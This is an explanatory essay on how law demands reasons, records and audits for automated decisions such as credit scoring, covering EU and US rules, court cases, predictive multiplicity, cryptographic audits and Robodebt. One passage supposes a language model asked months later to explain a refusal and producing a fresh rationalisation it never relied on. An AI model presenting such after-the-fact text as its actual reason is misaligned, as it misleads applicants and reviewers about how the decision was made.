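Article 86 of the EU's AI Act applies even if a decision isn't solely automated. The deployer must have based the decision on the output of certain high-risk systems, including most that assess people's creditworthiness, and the decision must have a serious adverse effect on the person. That person can then ask the deployer to explain the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. The lender would have to explain what the officer did as well as what the model did, and analyzing the model can't show what the officer did. The right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. It may also not cover the simplest models, because a scorecard whose points people set entirely by hand may not count as an AI system under the Act.

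### American credit notices

In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, have long required lenders to give reasons for refusing credit. A lender must generally notify an applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. If it refuses her, it must state the specific principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach the qualifying score. The official commentary adds that the reasons must describe factors the lender actually considered, but that the lender need not explain how or why a factor counted against her. American law thus requires less explanation than the *Dun & Bradstreet* judgment does, though the applicant usually gets the explanation sooner and without going to court.

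The commentary also addresses whom to compare the applicant with, a problem that attribution methods share. For scoring systems, a lender may look for the factors on which the applicant fell furthest below people who only just passed, or below all applicants. The lender may also use any other method that gives similar results.

The two comparisons can give different reasons on the lender's scorecard. Applicants who score exactly 50, the pass mark, all have no missed payments (40 points), three years at the same address (10 points) and a low income (0 points). Compared with them, the applicant lost 40 points on arrears and none on income, so her notice would give arrears as the only reason. If half of all applicants have the higher income, the average applicant gets 15 points for it, and the second comparison would add income as a reason. Both notices would be lawful and accurate. The commentary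 narrows the lender's discretion, but the lender can still choose between the comparisons, and that choice could change what the applicant does next.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it said that a lender may not use a model so complex that the lender can't give specific and accurate reasons. In 2023 it added that a lender may not pick the nearest reason from the regulation's sample form if that isn't the real one. Circulars are guidance, which the Bureau can withdraw without changing the law. If it withdrew both, a lender with an opaque model would still have to give specific reasons, because the Act and Regulation B require them.

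### Reasons for a reviewing court

If a US government agency had refused the loan, a court reviewing the refusal would judge it by the reasons the agency gave when it acted. The rule comes from *SEC v. Chenery* (1943). The Securities and Exchange Commission had stopped a company's managers from profiting from shares they bought during a reorganisation, basing its order on what it took to be settled judge-made rules. The Supreme Court found that those rules didn't support the order. It also refused to uphold the order on the basis of the Commission's own experience, because the Commission hadn't relied on that experience at the time. To get the same result, the Commission had to decide the case again for reasons drawn from its experience. The Court upheld that second order in 1947.

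In *Department of Homeland Security v. Regents of the University of California* (2020), the Supreme Court applied the rule to an explanation written after the decision. In 2017 the department ended a programme that protected people from deportation if they had been brought to the country as children, saying that the programme was unlawful. Nine months later, after a lower court had asked for a fuller explanation, a new secretary wrote a memorandum that added policy reasons. The Supreme Court refused to consider them. Brandes (2026) explains in *Record Sufficiency*, a paper on what decision records must contain, that the agency may elaborate on its original reason but may not supply new ones. The Court thought that this made agencies more accountable and spared the people challenging them from having to respond to changing reasons.

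The European Union's founding treaties and its Charter of Fundamental Rights place a general duty on EU institutions to state reasons for their decisions. The statement must disclose the institution's reasoning clearly and unequivocally. Brandes notes that EU courts treat an inadequate statement as a procedural defect, separate from whether the decision was lawful in substance. An institution can therefore lose a case over a decision it could have justified. The EU's Digital Services Act places a comparable duty on online platforms that remove a user's content.

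These rules for public bodies do not bind private lenders, but they address a difficulty that any forum faces when the actor explains itself only after someone complains.

### Why a later explanation is suspect

Once someone complains, the agency knows which objections it has to answer and can look for a reason that will withstand them. Software makes this search easy, because there are usually many true counterfactuals to choose from for a black-box model's decision.

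A later explanation may also describe something other than the decision. Suppose a language model recommended the refusal in March without writing any reasons, and an official asks it why in October. The model, perhaps by then a newer version with different instructions, generates a new text. That text could be right, but nobody relied on it in March. Brandes adds that a reader can't distinguish an accurate record written afterwards from a rationalisation, and concludes that whoever decides should make the record when issuing the decision.

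A replay from old records deserves more trust because it gives the applicant the same 10 points in October as in March, regardless of what the agency would prefer. But a reviewing court also wants to know why the agency thought the refusal was acceptable, and no calculation can recover that reason if no official considered the question in March.

The American rule leaves room for later explanation. When an agency's stated reasons are too thin to review, the court can ask the agency to say more. An agency that wrote "arrears" in its letter could explain in court which payments the applicant had missed. An agency that wrote only "score below 50" would have more trouble if it later produced a ranking of factors that none of its officials had seen. It could call the ranking an elaboration, since the factors produced the score, but the applicant could answer that the agency's only reason was the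 number. *Chenery* doesn't settle that argument, because the Court assumed that someone at the agency had a reason.

### Records under the AI Act

The AI Act's rules on documents and logs mainly serve the authorities that supervise high-risk systems. The duties fall on different companies.

| Article | Who must act | What the Act requires |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Provider | Write technical documentation before the system goes on the market, and keep it up to date |
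| 12 | Provider | Build the system so that it can record events automatically throughout its life |
| 19 | Provider | Keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployer | Follow the instructions for use, assign competent people to oversee the system, monitor it, and keep the logs under its control, generally for at least six months |

Article 11 supports audits by requiring documentation that shows the system meets the Act's requirements. But for credit models, the provider normally assesses compliance itself. Among the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, only biometric systems currently require an outside assessment body, according to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July. The amendment also lets small and medium-sized companies, and somewhat larger ones that it calls small mid-caps, submit the documentation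 in a simplified form.

Articles 12, 19 and 26 concern traceability but leave much of its content unspecified. Zhao observes that Article 12 requires automatic recording without specifying which records would settle a particular claim. The article sets minimum fields only for remote biometric identification. The Act may therefore leave the lender's log without a field for the officer's approval.

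Records need more detail when the system is an AI agent that takes several steps. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (Mahale, 2026) simulated a chain in which one step retrieved information, a later step acted on it, and two others had no effect. One method, which finds the point at which the outcome became fixed, picked the acting step in all 60 runs. Another, which finds the step whose own choice made the most difference, picked the retrieval step in 52 of them. If the lender's agent fetched the wrong woman's credit file and then recorded a refusal, an investigator could defensibly blame either step. The second method also needs the random choices the agent made during the original run, which an ordinary log of actions may omit. The simulation used a toy chain rather than a working product, but it suggests that an instruction to "record the events" is fairly vague.

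These duties do not apply yet. The Act originally set their start date as 2 August 2026. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved it to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III, which include credit scoring and hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for systems tied to the products in Annex I, such as medical devices. The regulation's stated reasons for the delay are late technical standards and the slow establishment of national authorities.

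Even then, many existing systems will be exempt. If a high-risk system was already on the market before the relevant date, the amended Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly afterwards. The exemption also covers further copies of the same model, as long as the design stays the same. If the software company starts selling the lender's model in November 2027 and never significantly alters it, the logging rules might never apply to it. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

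The right to an explanation in Article 86 isn't in the postponed part of the Act. Mahale therefore describes a gap in which people have had the right since 2 August 2026, while the logs and documents that could support an explanation aren't due until December 2027. The Act's text does create this gap, but the right may be weaker in the meantime than this suggests. The article that classifies systems as high-risk is also postponed, and the exemption for existing systems refers to the whole Act. A lender could argue from either that Article 86 doesn't yet bind it. Until a court rules on this, the applicant would do better to rely on the GDPR if she can.

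### The duty to find out about bias

English law makes public bodies responsible for some of the auditing of the automated systems they use. South Wales Police trialled live facial recognition, which compared the faces of passers-by with a watchlist, and Ed Bridges, a civil liberties campaigner, challenged its use in Cardiff. In *R (Bridges) v South Wales Police* (2020), the Court of Appeal found the deployment unlawful on several grounds. One was that the force had never satisfied itself, directly or through independent verification, that the software was free of unacceptable bias by race or sex.

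The force broke the law by not finding out whether the software was biased, even though nobody had proved that it was. Equality legislation requires public bodies to consider how their actions may affect different groups. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential, which the court called understandable, but the court said that this didn't relieve the force of a duty it could not delegate. Having an officer check each match before anyone acted on it wasn't enough either, because people also make mistakes in identifying faces.

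A public lender in England would similarly have to make reasonable enquiries about its model, and a software company's assurance would probably not be enough unless the lender could verify it. The duty doesn't require a perfect result or a particular test, so two public lenders could do quite different amounts of checking and both comply. It also doesn't address the applicant's individual refusal.

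A lender may need data on race to test for racial bias, but privacy law restricts the use of that data. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 now permits deployers to use it to detect and correct bias when this is strictly necessary and they meet a list of safeguards. The regulation states that this permission creates no obligation to look for bias. *Bridges* is stricter for the bodies it covers, because the breach in that case was the failure to look for bias.

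### Machine output as evidence

Suppose the applicant sues, and the lender brings its log to court. If the lender wants to prove only that its model gave her 10 points, the court has to know that the log is authentic, and a flawless hash chain would help show that. But the hash chain would do almost nothing to prove that she would probably have defaulted, because for that the court needs grounds for believing the score.

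Rule 702 of the Federal Rules of Evidence requires an expert opinion in US federal court to rest on sufficient facts and on reliable methods, reliably applied. An expert who relies on AI has to meet that test, but the rule doesn't clearly apply when no expert testifies. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026), which drafts evidence rules for the federal courts, gives the example of a witness who ran a facial recognition program but has no idea how it works. In an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem* (2026), the law professor Jeffrey Bellin writes that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the defendant as the culprit.

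The committee proposed a new Rule 707, which would hold machine-generated output to the standard for experts, and published a draft for comment in August 2025. Some commenters saw no problem to solve yet. Others, including the American Civil Liberties Union, replied that courts were already seeing AI evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. Most commenters thought the draft's term "machine-generated" was too broad.

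In May 2026 the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules revised the draft but took it no further. The new version refers to artificial intelligence, requires advance notice to the other side, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced the output. In exceptional circumstances, a court could accept other proof. The accompanying note lists what a judge should usually consider:

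- whether the input and training data suit the people involved in the case;
- whether anyone has validated the system in similar conditions;
- what records the system keeps and deletes, and whether someone can reproduce or audit its output;
- whether evaluators independent of the developer have tested it, and whether they and the opposing party can get access to it;
- whether the opposing party has learned enough about how and why it works.

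This list involves all three properties, but the committee doesn't weigh them equally. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the court should usually find that its reliability has not been shown. The party offering the evidence can overcome this by having an expert describe the system's training and show, for example through validation studies, that it rarely errs. So a well-tested black box could be admissible. That may be reasonable for evidence, where the court wants to know whether a statement is probably true. But a low error rate across thousands of borrowers would be a poor reason to give for refusing a loan, because the applicant still wouldn't know what counted against her.

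Rule 707 is not law and may never become law. In May, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) put its earliest possible effective date more than three years away. The committee scheduled an October symposium on whether the rule was needed, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from the advocacy group LCJ. Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* describes officials as "inching toward mothballing" the project. For now, federal judges must use the existing rules. English courts are more trusting and presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't.

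The table pairs each demand with the property that would do most to meet it. When a demand is for a justification, the three properties can provide evidence, but a person still has to give the reason.

| Demand | Addressee | When the material must exist | Property that would meet it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR explanation (*Dun & Bradstreet*) | The person affected; an authority or court if there are trade secrets | When she asks | Interpretability, with traceability of her data |
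| AI Act, Article 86 | The person affected | When she asks | Interpretability, with traceability of what people did |
| US credit notice | The applicant | Usually within 30 days of a complete application | Interpretability |
| Grounds for US agency action (*Chenery*, *Regents*) | The reviewing court | When the agency decides | None alone; traceability can preserve a reason that an official gave |
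| EU duty to state reasons | The person affected and the reviewing court | When the institution decides | None alone; traceability can preserve the statement |
| AI Act, Article 11 | Authorities and assessment bodies | Before the system goes on the market | Auditability |
| AI Act, Articles 12, 19 and 26 (logs) | Mainly authorities | While the system runs, then usually at least six months | Traceability |
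| Enquiries about bias (*Bridges*) | The court reviewing a public body | Before and during use | Auditability |
| Reliable machine evidence (Rule 702; draft Rule 707) | The trial court and the opposing party | Before the court admits it | Auditability, helped by the other two |

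## How can a system pass an audit and still not be explainable to a court?

Suppose the regulator finds that the lender meets the four-fifths rule for approval rates, and the applicant then sues over her refusal. The finding would help the lender's defence if she claimed that the lender disadvantages women as a group, but it is irrelevant if she claims that the lender had no good reason to refuse *her*, even if the auditor made no mistakes.

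### From a class of decisions to one person

The argument has four steps.

1. An auditor tests a class of decisions, such as all the applications from one spring, against a standard fixed beforehand. The finding is a statement about that class.
2. A court decides one person's case. It looks for a reason that applied to her, that connects to a legal rule, and that she can contest, for example by proving that the arrears in her file are not hers.
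3. A statement about a class can be true whatever happened to one of its members.
4. An auditor can therefore establish everything the standard requires without giving the court a reason for the refusal.

Some standards cover every decision a system makes. If an auditor establishes that a lender's model never uses postcodes, then the model didn't refuse this applicant because of her postcode. That rules out one bad reason, but the court still needs to know the actual reason. Verma and colleagues consider it an advantage of auditability that it allows formal oversight where explainability is lacking. This is useful to a regulator, but it also means that a lender can pass an audit without having worked out a reason for any single refusal.

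### Two models with the same results

Suppose the lender is choosing between two versions of its scorecard. Model A gives the 40 points to anyone whose credit bureau record shows no missed payments. Model B does not use bureau records and gives the 40 points for a year of rent paid on time. The other points and the pass mark of 50 are the same in both.

The applicant pays her rent on time, but her bureau file contains another woman's arrears. A florist with the same low income and the same three years at one address is often late with the rent but has a clean bureau file. The two models agree about the other 198 applicants. Suppose also that both the applicant and the florist would have repaid, and that everyone knows who would have repaid, which never happens in practice.

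| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Women approved | 40 of 100 | 40 of 100 |
| Men approved | 50 of 100 | 50 of 100 |
| Approved women who default | 4 | 4 |
| Approved men who default | 5 | 5 |
| Refused women who would have repaid | 18 | 18 |
| Refused men who would have repaid | 12 | 12 |
| The applicant | 10 points, refused | 50 points, approved |
| The florist | 50 points, approved | 10 points, refused |

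An auditor who works from the group totals has to reach the same finding about both models, whichever fairness standard the regulator has chosen. Yet Model A refuses the applicant and Model B approves her. The finding is compatible with either outcome, so it can't be the reason for either one.

The totals also conceal how much the models disagree. Each makes 39 errors. In a yes-or-no decision, two models disagree about a person exactly when one of them is wrong and the other is right, so:

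disagreements = errors of A + errors of B − 2 × errors they share

The two models in the table make 39 errors each and share 38 of them, so they disagree about 39 + 39 − 76 = 2 of the 200 applicants. If they shared none, they would disagree about 78, and every total in the table could still be the same.

An auditor could read Model A's scorecard and see that the arrears lowered the applicant's score by 40 points. But the auditor would then be explaining a decision, which the four-fifths rule doesn't require, and could do so only because the model is easy to read.

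### How often do equally good models disagree?

Researchers call this problem predictive multiplicity. A Rashomon set is a collection of models that perform about equally well, named after the film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one crime. The two diabetes models that Bordt and colleagues compared, for example, disagreed in 6% of cases.

If one model refuses a loan that an equally accurate model would grant, the person refused has grounds to question whether the decision was fair and objective. *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (2026) describes this problem using Black, Raghavan and Barocas's phrase "crisis of justifiability". *On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) reports that in medicine, such disagreement can come from the random seed, the arbitrary number that starts off a model's training. A patient's prediction may therefore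 depend on that number rather than on any meaningful pattern in the data.

*Measuring consistency via ensemble margin and local prediction variability* (2026) defines a way to measure the disagreement for one person. Her discrepancy is the share of equally good models that contradict the model in use. A local version averages over slightly altered copies of her data. If the lender trained 100 equally accurate models and 30 would have approved the applicant it rejected, her discrepancy would be 0.30. Unlike an approval rate, this number is about her, and a court could probably make some use of it. But it only measures how easily the decision could have gone the other way and doesn't explain why the model rejected her.

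*Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (2026) concludes that even when many good models exist, their disagreement can be far milder than a worst-case analysis suggests, because it depends on how much their predictions overlap. For the lender, the worst case was 78 disputed applicants, but only two were actually disputed. The paper adds that an institution can look at where the disputed cases fall and settle them by a principle it already accepts, such as giving the person the benefit of the doubt. Under that policy, the lender would approve both the applicant and the florist.

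Picking one good model out of several is not obviously wrong. A lender also has to pick a pass mark, and 50 may be no better than 51. The lender could tell the court that it preferred bureau records because more applicants have them, and the court could judge that reason. If it used Model A only because the software produced it first, it would have no reason to give. The auditor's totals would be the same whether or not the lender had a reason.

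### Proof that a hidden rule was followed

The gap between passing an audit and explaining a decision is about as wide as it can get with cryptographic audits, which let a lender prove that it applied a rule correctly without showing anyone the rule. Kroll, Huey and colleagues developed this idea in *Accountable Algorithms* (2017) for decisions such as visa lotteries and credit. They wanted organisations to be able to prove "procedural regularity", meaning that they made every decision under rules fixed in advance and applied consistently.

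The basic tool for this kind of audit is a cryptographic commitment, which works like a sealed envelope. The lender runs a file through a calculation that produces a short string, the commitment, and a separate key for opening it. Nobody can work out the file from the string, and the lender can't later pass off a different file as the original.

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender commits to its scorecard. It publishes this commitment, A, somewhere with a reliable date, such as a newspaper.
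2. When the applicant applies, the lender makes a commitment, B, to the data it used and another, C, to its decision.
3. The lender publishes a zero-knowledge proof, a piece of mathematics that convinces anyone who checks it that the rule sealed in A, applied to the data sealed in B, gives the result sealed in C. The checker learns nothing else.
4. The lender can add a proof that the rule has some stated property, for example that the applicant's score would have been the same if she were a man.
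5. If she sues, the court can order the lender to open the envelopes, and can check that the contents match what the lender sealed.

It is possible to check a calculation without seeing the numbers, and a sum is simple enough to do by hand. The applicant scored 0 for her payment record, 0 for income and 10 for her address. The lender counts these in tens, as 0, 0 and 1. To seal a number *x*, it picks a secret key *r*, works out 2^*x* × 3^*r*, divides by 23 and keeps the remainder.

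| Line | Points, in tens | Secret key | Calculation | Sealed value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment record | 0 | 4 | 3^4 = 81 | 12 |
| Income | 0 | 2 | 3^2 = 9 | 9 |
| Address | 1 | 3 | 2 × 3^3 = 54 | 8 |
| Total | 1 | 9 | 2 × 3^9 = 39,366 | 13 |

The lender publishes 12, 9 and 8, and says that the total is 1 and its key is 9. A checker multiplies the three sealed values and gets 864, which leaves a remainder of 13 when divided by 23. The stated total and key also give 13. This works because multiplying powers adds their exponents, so the sealed values multiply exactly when the hidden points add. The checker now knows that the lines add up to 10 points, but not which line earned them, since each sealed value could hide any number from 0 to 10 under a suitable key. (With numbers this small, a cheat could find a second way to open an envelope. Real systems use far larger ones.)

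Full zero-knowledge proofs extend this from sums to entire models. The software rewrites the model as a circuit *C*, which is a long series of additions and multiplications. The lender then proves that it knows secret values *w* for which *C*(*x*, *w*) = *y*, where *x* is the public input and *y* is the public result.

In 2017 this was mostly a proposal, but it is now practical for models of moderate size. Scaramuzza, Ferreira and colleagues (2025), in *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything*, built an auditing framework around the example of a bank that has to prove its credit scores come from an approved model. With a small neural network trained on the German Credit dataset, proving one decision took about 0.7 seconds and checking the proof took about 0.15. Proving was roughly 100,000 times slower than running the network, but the lender could prove the 209 scores it logged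 on that Tuesday in under three minutes. For an image-recognition network with 3.5 million parameters, proving took about eight seconds. Zhang and Dong (2025), in *FairZK*, proved the fairness of a hidden model with 47 million parameters in 343 seconds. They saved time by calculating fairness from the parameters and aggregate information about the inputs, so their proof doesn't depend on any specific set of applicants.

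### What the proof leaves unknown

Like a replay, the proof would repeat the mistake about the applicant's arrears, because it verifies the calculation but not the data. The framework by Scaramuzza and colleagues can restrict the inputs to a set that a regulator has approved. This prevents the lender from using other data, but the approved data could still be wrong.

The lender might also run a different model on real applicants, and the proof would not reveal this because it covers the model the lender committed to. Scaramuzza and colleagues call this the deployment integrity gap and compare the danger to Volkswagen's cars, whose software behaved differently during emissions tests. Closing the gap takes further evidence, such as confirmation from special hardware of which program is running. The proof also applies to a slightly rounded copy of the model. The rounding error is at most about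 one part in a thousand, which could still matter to an applicant at the cut-off.

Unless the lender also proves something about the rule's contents, the envelope could hold a scorecard that deducts points for living in certain postcodes. Kroll and colleagues write that proving software matches its specification does not establish whether the specification is lawful or good policy, and that showing a procedure is well justified is a separate challenge.

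Someone also has to choose which property to prove. A proof that the score ignores sex would miss a penalty for part-time work, just as a test with paired applications would. Kim replied to Kroll and colleagues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination* (2017) that technical tools alone cannot prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in broader social processes rather than in the code. This is a fair criticism of anyone who treats the proof as a certificate of fairness, but it has less force against the narrower aim of procedural regularity.

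The proof would settle some questions for a court. If the lender committed to its rule in January, it can't substitute a more defensible one after the applicant complains in October. If it refuses to reveal the rule or has lost the key needed to do so, Kroll and colleagues suggest that the court could assume the worst about the rule. But *Dun & Bradstreet* entitled CK to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and a valid proof would show only that the company had applied the rule it committed to, not how that rule worked. If the rule turned out to be a network with 47 million parameters, the court would know which model had refused the applicant but might still be unable to say why.

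### The Apple Card

In November 2019 a technology entrepreneur complained on Twitter that the Apple Card had offered him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns. A customer service agent couldn't explain the difference. One of Apple's co-founders reported a similar gap between his limit and his wife's. Within days, Goldman Sachs, which issued the card, raised both women's limits to match their husbands'.

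In its *Report on Apple Card Investigation* (2021), the New York State Department of Financial Services examined the bank's decisions on nearly 400,000 New York applicants using regression analysis, a standard statistical technique for separating the effects of different factors. Women and men with equivalent credit characteristics had similar outcomes, and the Department found no unlawful discrimination, either deliberate or resulting from neutral rules.

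The Department also asked the bank to explain its decisions about the people who had complained. The bank could explain every decision, citing factors such as credit scores, debts, income and missed payments. Many couples had assumed that sharing their finances entitled them to equal terms, but their credit histories differed, for instance because only one partner was named on the mortgage.

The customers had heard little of this. American law requires lenders to give reasons when they refuse credit, but not when they set a credit limit lower than the customer expected. The bank had also made new cardholders wait six months before they could appeal. The Department concluded that the lack of transparency had caused confusion that the bank could have reduced.

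This model was therefore explainable, at least to a regulator that could demand answers and had the data to check them. The customers had no explanation because nobody was required to give them one, and the clean audit did not change that. No court tested the bank's reasons, so it is hard to say how well they would have held up if an opposing party had challenged them.

The audit also had no bearing on parts of the business that it didn't test. In October 2024 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took action against Apple and Goldman Sachs over the same card, in a case worth about $89 million (Michigan Public, 2024). According to the CFPB's *Goldman Sachs Bank USA*, the bank had failed to investigate disputed charges properly, and its board had heard four days before the launch that the disputes system was "not fully ready". This doesn't contradict the audit, because a bank can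 treat men and women alike when it sets their credit limits and still mishandle complaints from both.

### The Houston teachers

The Houston school district rated its teachers partly by software from a company called SAS. The software compared the growth in each teacher's students' test scores with the statewide average and divided the difference by its margin of error. Teachers who scored below −2 fell into the lowest of five bands. The district aimed to keep no more than 15% of the teachers it rated ineffective. SAS treated its formulas as trade secrets, and neither the teachers nor the district could see them.

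The teachers' union and nine teachers sued the district. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), the US District Court for the Southern District of Texas considered two questions, one about the scoring system as a whole and one about the individual teacher. The first was whether the scores had a rational connection to the district's goal of employing effective teachers. The constitutional standard is loose enough to permit "blunt tools", and one of the teachers' own experts had agreed that there was pretty good evidence of a correlation between the scores and teachers' effect on test results. The district won on this point.

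The other question was whether the procedure was fair to a teacher who faced dismissal. She was entitled to know the cause in enough detail to show any error in it. The district conceded that teachers could not reproduce their own scores, and the teachers' expert had failed to do so even with far more access than any teacher had. Scores could be wrong, and the district had told teachers that correcting one would require paying to reanalyze the whole district, which might change everyone else's score. A difference of a few hundredths of a point could also move a teacher into another band. The court refused to dismiss the claim that the procedure was unfair.

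The comparison with an audit is imperfect, because a court that asks whether a policy is rational demands much less than a competent auditor would, and because nobody had audited these scores. The district admitted that it had neither verified them nor paid anyone else to. But even a good audit would not have fixed the problem that troubled the court. If an auditor had shown that 99% of the scores were correct, a teacher whose score was wrong would still have had no way to find out.

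The court let SAS keep its algorithms secret. It said that if a public agency makes high-stakes decisions with secret algorithms that are incompatible with due process, the remedy is to overturn the policy. It never had to do so, because it only refused to rule for the district without a trial, and the two sides settled in October 2017 (Education Week, 2017). According to *Federal Suit Settlement*, a press release from the AFT, the Houston teachers' national union, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers over their scores as long as the teachers couldn't independently test or challenge them.

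### A secret score at sentencing

In *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court seems to have accepted the use of a secret scoring method, which the Houston court would not. Prosecutors said that Loomis had driven the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied this, but pleaded guilty to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. COMPAS, the risk-scoring software, rated him high on all three of its scales, and the sentencing judge mentioned this when he ruled out probation. Loomis argued that he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy because the maker kept the software's weights secret.

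The court answered that Loomis could check the 21 questions and answers listed in the report, such as the number of times police had arrested him, and could argue that other facts made the score wrong. This right to check the inputs would have let the applicant get another woman's arrears removed from her file, but Loomis still couldn't learn how much any of his answers had counted toward the score.

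The court couldn't rely on a local audit either, because Wisconsin had not finished testing COMPAS on its own population, although New York had studied the tool and found its accuracy satisfactory. The court also noted that COMPAS compares an offender with a group that has similar data and does not predict his individual likelihood of reoffending. It therefore required reports containing these scores to warn judges about the secret weights, the missing Wisconsin study, the questions about racial disparities and the need for continued testing. It also ruled that a score must not be the determinative factor in deciding whether someone can live safely under supervision in the community.

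The appeal court upheld Loomis's sentence because the judge had given other reasons for it, including the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's history under supervision, and had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the score. The court could review those reasons in the ordinary way. In Houston, the score was often the reason for the decision, which largely explains why the two cases ended differently.

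The Wisconsin solution is still uncomfortable. If the scores never change a sentence, showing them to judges has little point. If they sometimes do, the affected defendants can't properly contest part of what lengthened their time in prison, and a judge's assurance that the score made no difference is hard to test.

### Courts can't see inside people either

Someone who favours black boxes might object that this holds software to a standard nobody applies to people. A court accepts the decisions of loan officers and judges even though it can't inspect their neurons, and people often give reasons that had little to do with why they decided. The Wisconsin Supreme Court complained in *Loomis* that criminal justice had often left important questions, such as how long supervision should last, to a judge's intuition or an officer's standard practice.

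This is a good objection to the demand to see inside a model, but a weak one to the demand for reasons, because courts demand reasons from people too. In Wisconsin, a judge who imposes a sentence without explaining the reasoning has made an error that a higher court can correct. A loan officer's stated reason may be a rationalisation, but the lender is committed to it, and a lawyer can test whether it is false or unlawful. An approval ratio of 0.80 doesn't commit the lender to any claim about the applicant.

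Expert evidence is a closer parallel, since a judge may not understand how a laboratory reached its result. The Houston court relied on a 1982 case, *Banks v. Federal Aviation Administration*, about two air traffic controllers who lost their jobs after a laboratory reported traces of cocaine in their urine. They knew the laboratory's general methods and could cross-examine its director. But the appeal court overturned the dismissals because the samples no longer existed and the controllers couldn't have them retested. The controllers won even though drug testing was a widely accepted method. The Houston court contrasted this with teacher scores, which scholars were still arguing about.

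On this evidence, a court can accept a method it doesn't understand if the affected person has a real chance to show that it went wrong in her case. Software could meet that condition more easily than people do. An expert for the applicant could run the lender's model again without the arrears and see whether it approved her, but couldn't rerun a loan officer's decision in the same way. Kroll and colleagues similarly argue that human biases can be difficult to find and remove, while an organisation can declare a program's purpose before using it and outsiders can verify the program afterwards. The applicant loses this advantage if the lender deletes the model or her data, or refuses to let her expert use them, and the lender could do any of these things after passing the regulator's audit.

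### Explained decisions that nobody can audit

A system can also be explainable to a court without being auditable. Suppose the lender uses its readable scorecard and tells each person it refuses exactly where they lost points. The explanations are faithful, the reasons are lawful, and any of them would hold up in court. But the credit officer waives refusals mostly for men, and an auditor couldn't find this in the lender's records because they include neither the waivers nor anyone's sex.

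A woman who lost 40 points for arrears can confirm that the arrears are hers and that the rule is the published one, but she can't see that the officer approved men with the same arrears. An auditor who suspected this would have no figures to calculate a ratio from. The men are unlikely to raise the matter. Kroll and colleagues say that a system in which people check their own decisions is bad at catching departures from the rules when those departures favour the person checking. They add that some properties of a rule, including whether it discriminates, can be examined only across individuals.

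In a 1991 study of car dealers by the law professor Ian Ayres, testers used the same strategy to bargain for new cars. Women and members of minorities got worse prices than white men. A buyer in any one of those showrooms would have seen nothing unusual in the whole negotiation.

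## What happened in cases where some of the three were present?

Real systems usually have some of the three properties and lack others. Courts, tribunals or public inquiries have examined an Australian welfare scheme, a British accounting system, a car's driver-assistance software and an airline's chatbot. Their judgments and reports show who held the relevant information, how long it took anyone to act on it, and what happened then.

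### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used a scheme known as Robodebt to recover benefits it believed it had overpaid. A person's benefit depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the tax office's records gave only totals for longer periods, often a whole year. If nobody supplied better figures, the scheme spread the total evenly over the fortnights. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, calls this "income averaging".

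Suppose a woman earns A$2,000 a fortnight for 13 fortnights, then loses her job and earns nothing for the next 13 while she is on benefits. Her income for the year is A$26,000, which averages A$1,000 a fortnight. Suppose also that the benefit follows a simplified rule: it pays A$500 a fortnight, less 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100.

| | What happened | What averaging assumed |
|---|---|---|
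| Income in each fortnight on benefits | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due each fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due over 13 fortnights | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Benefit paid | A$6,500 | A$6,500 |
| Debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

The errors don't cancel out over the year. Averaging also understates her income for the months she worked, but she claimed no benefits then, so the government has nothing to give back. Her annual total is accurate and the division is correct, so an auditor who checked only the data and the arithmetic would find nothing wrong.

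The woman could work all this out herself, but she would struggle to prove it, because the government had only the annual figure and expected her to supply payslips or bank statements for each fortnight. The scheme went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips more than five years old. According to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by Australia's banking regulator, heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government persisted with the scheme for almost three more years.

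Government lawyers had seen the legal problem before the scheme started. The Department of Human Services paid benefits and designed the scheme, while the Department of Social Services was responsible for welfare policy. According to LSJ, an Australian legal journal, Social Services received advice in November 2014 that averaging "did not accord with legislation". The Royal Commission found no evidence that anyone passed this advice to Human Services at the time. The proposal to cabinet said the scheme needed no change in the law.

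Later warnings were no more effective. Neilson (2023) writes in *‘Compromised’ in-house lawyers condemned in robodebt report* that in September 2017, when people were already questioning whether averaging was lawful, the Social Services legal team sought advice to justify it.

Outside checks also failed to stop the scheme. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who handles complaints about federal agencies, investigated it, but the resulting 2017 report left out concerns about its legality. The Canberra Times reports that the Royal Commission found this omission gave the scheme "a veneer of legitimacy". The investigation was a kind of audit, but its scope excluded the most important question, which was whether the scheme was legal.

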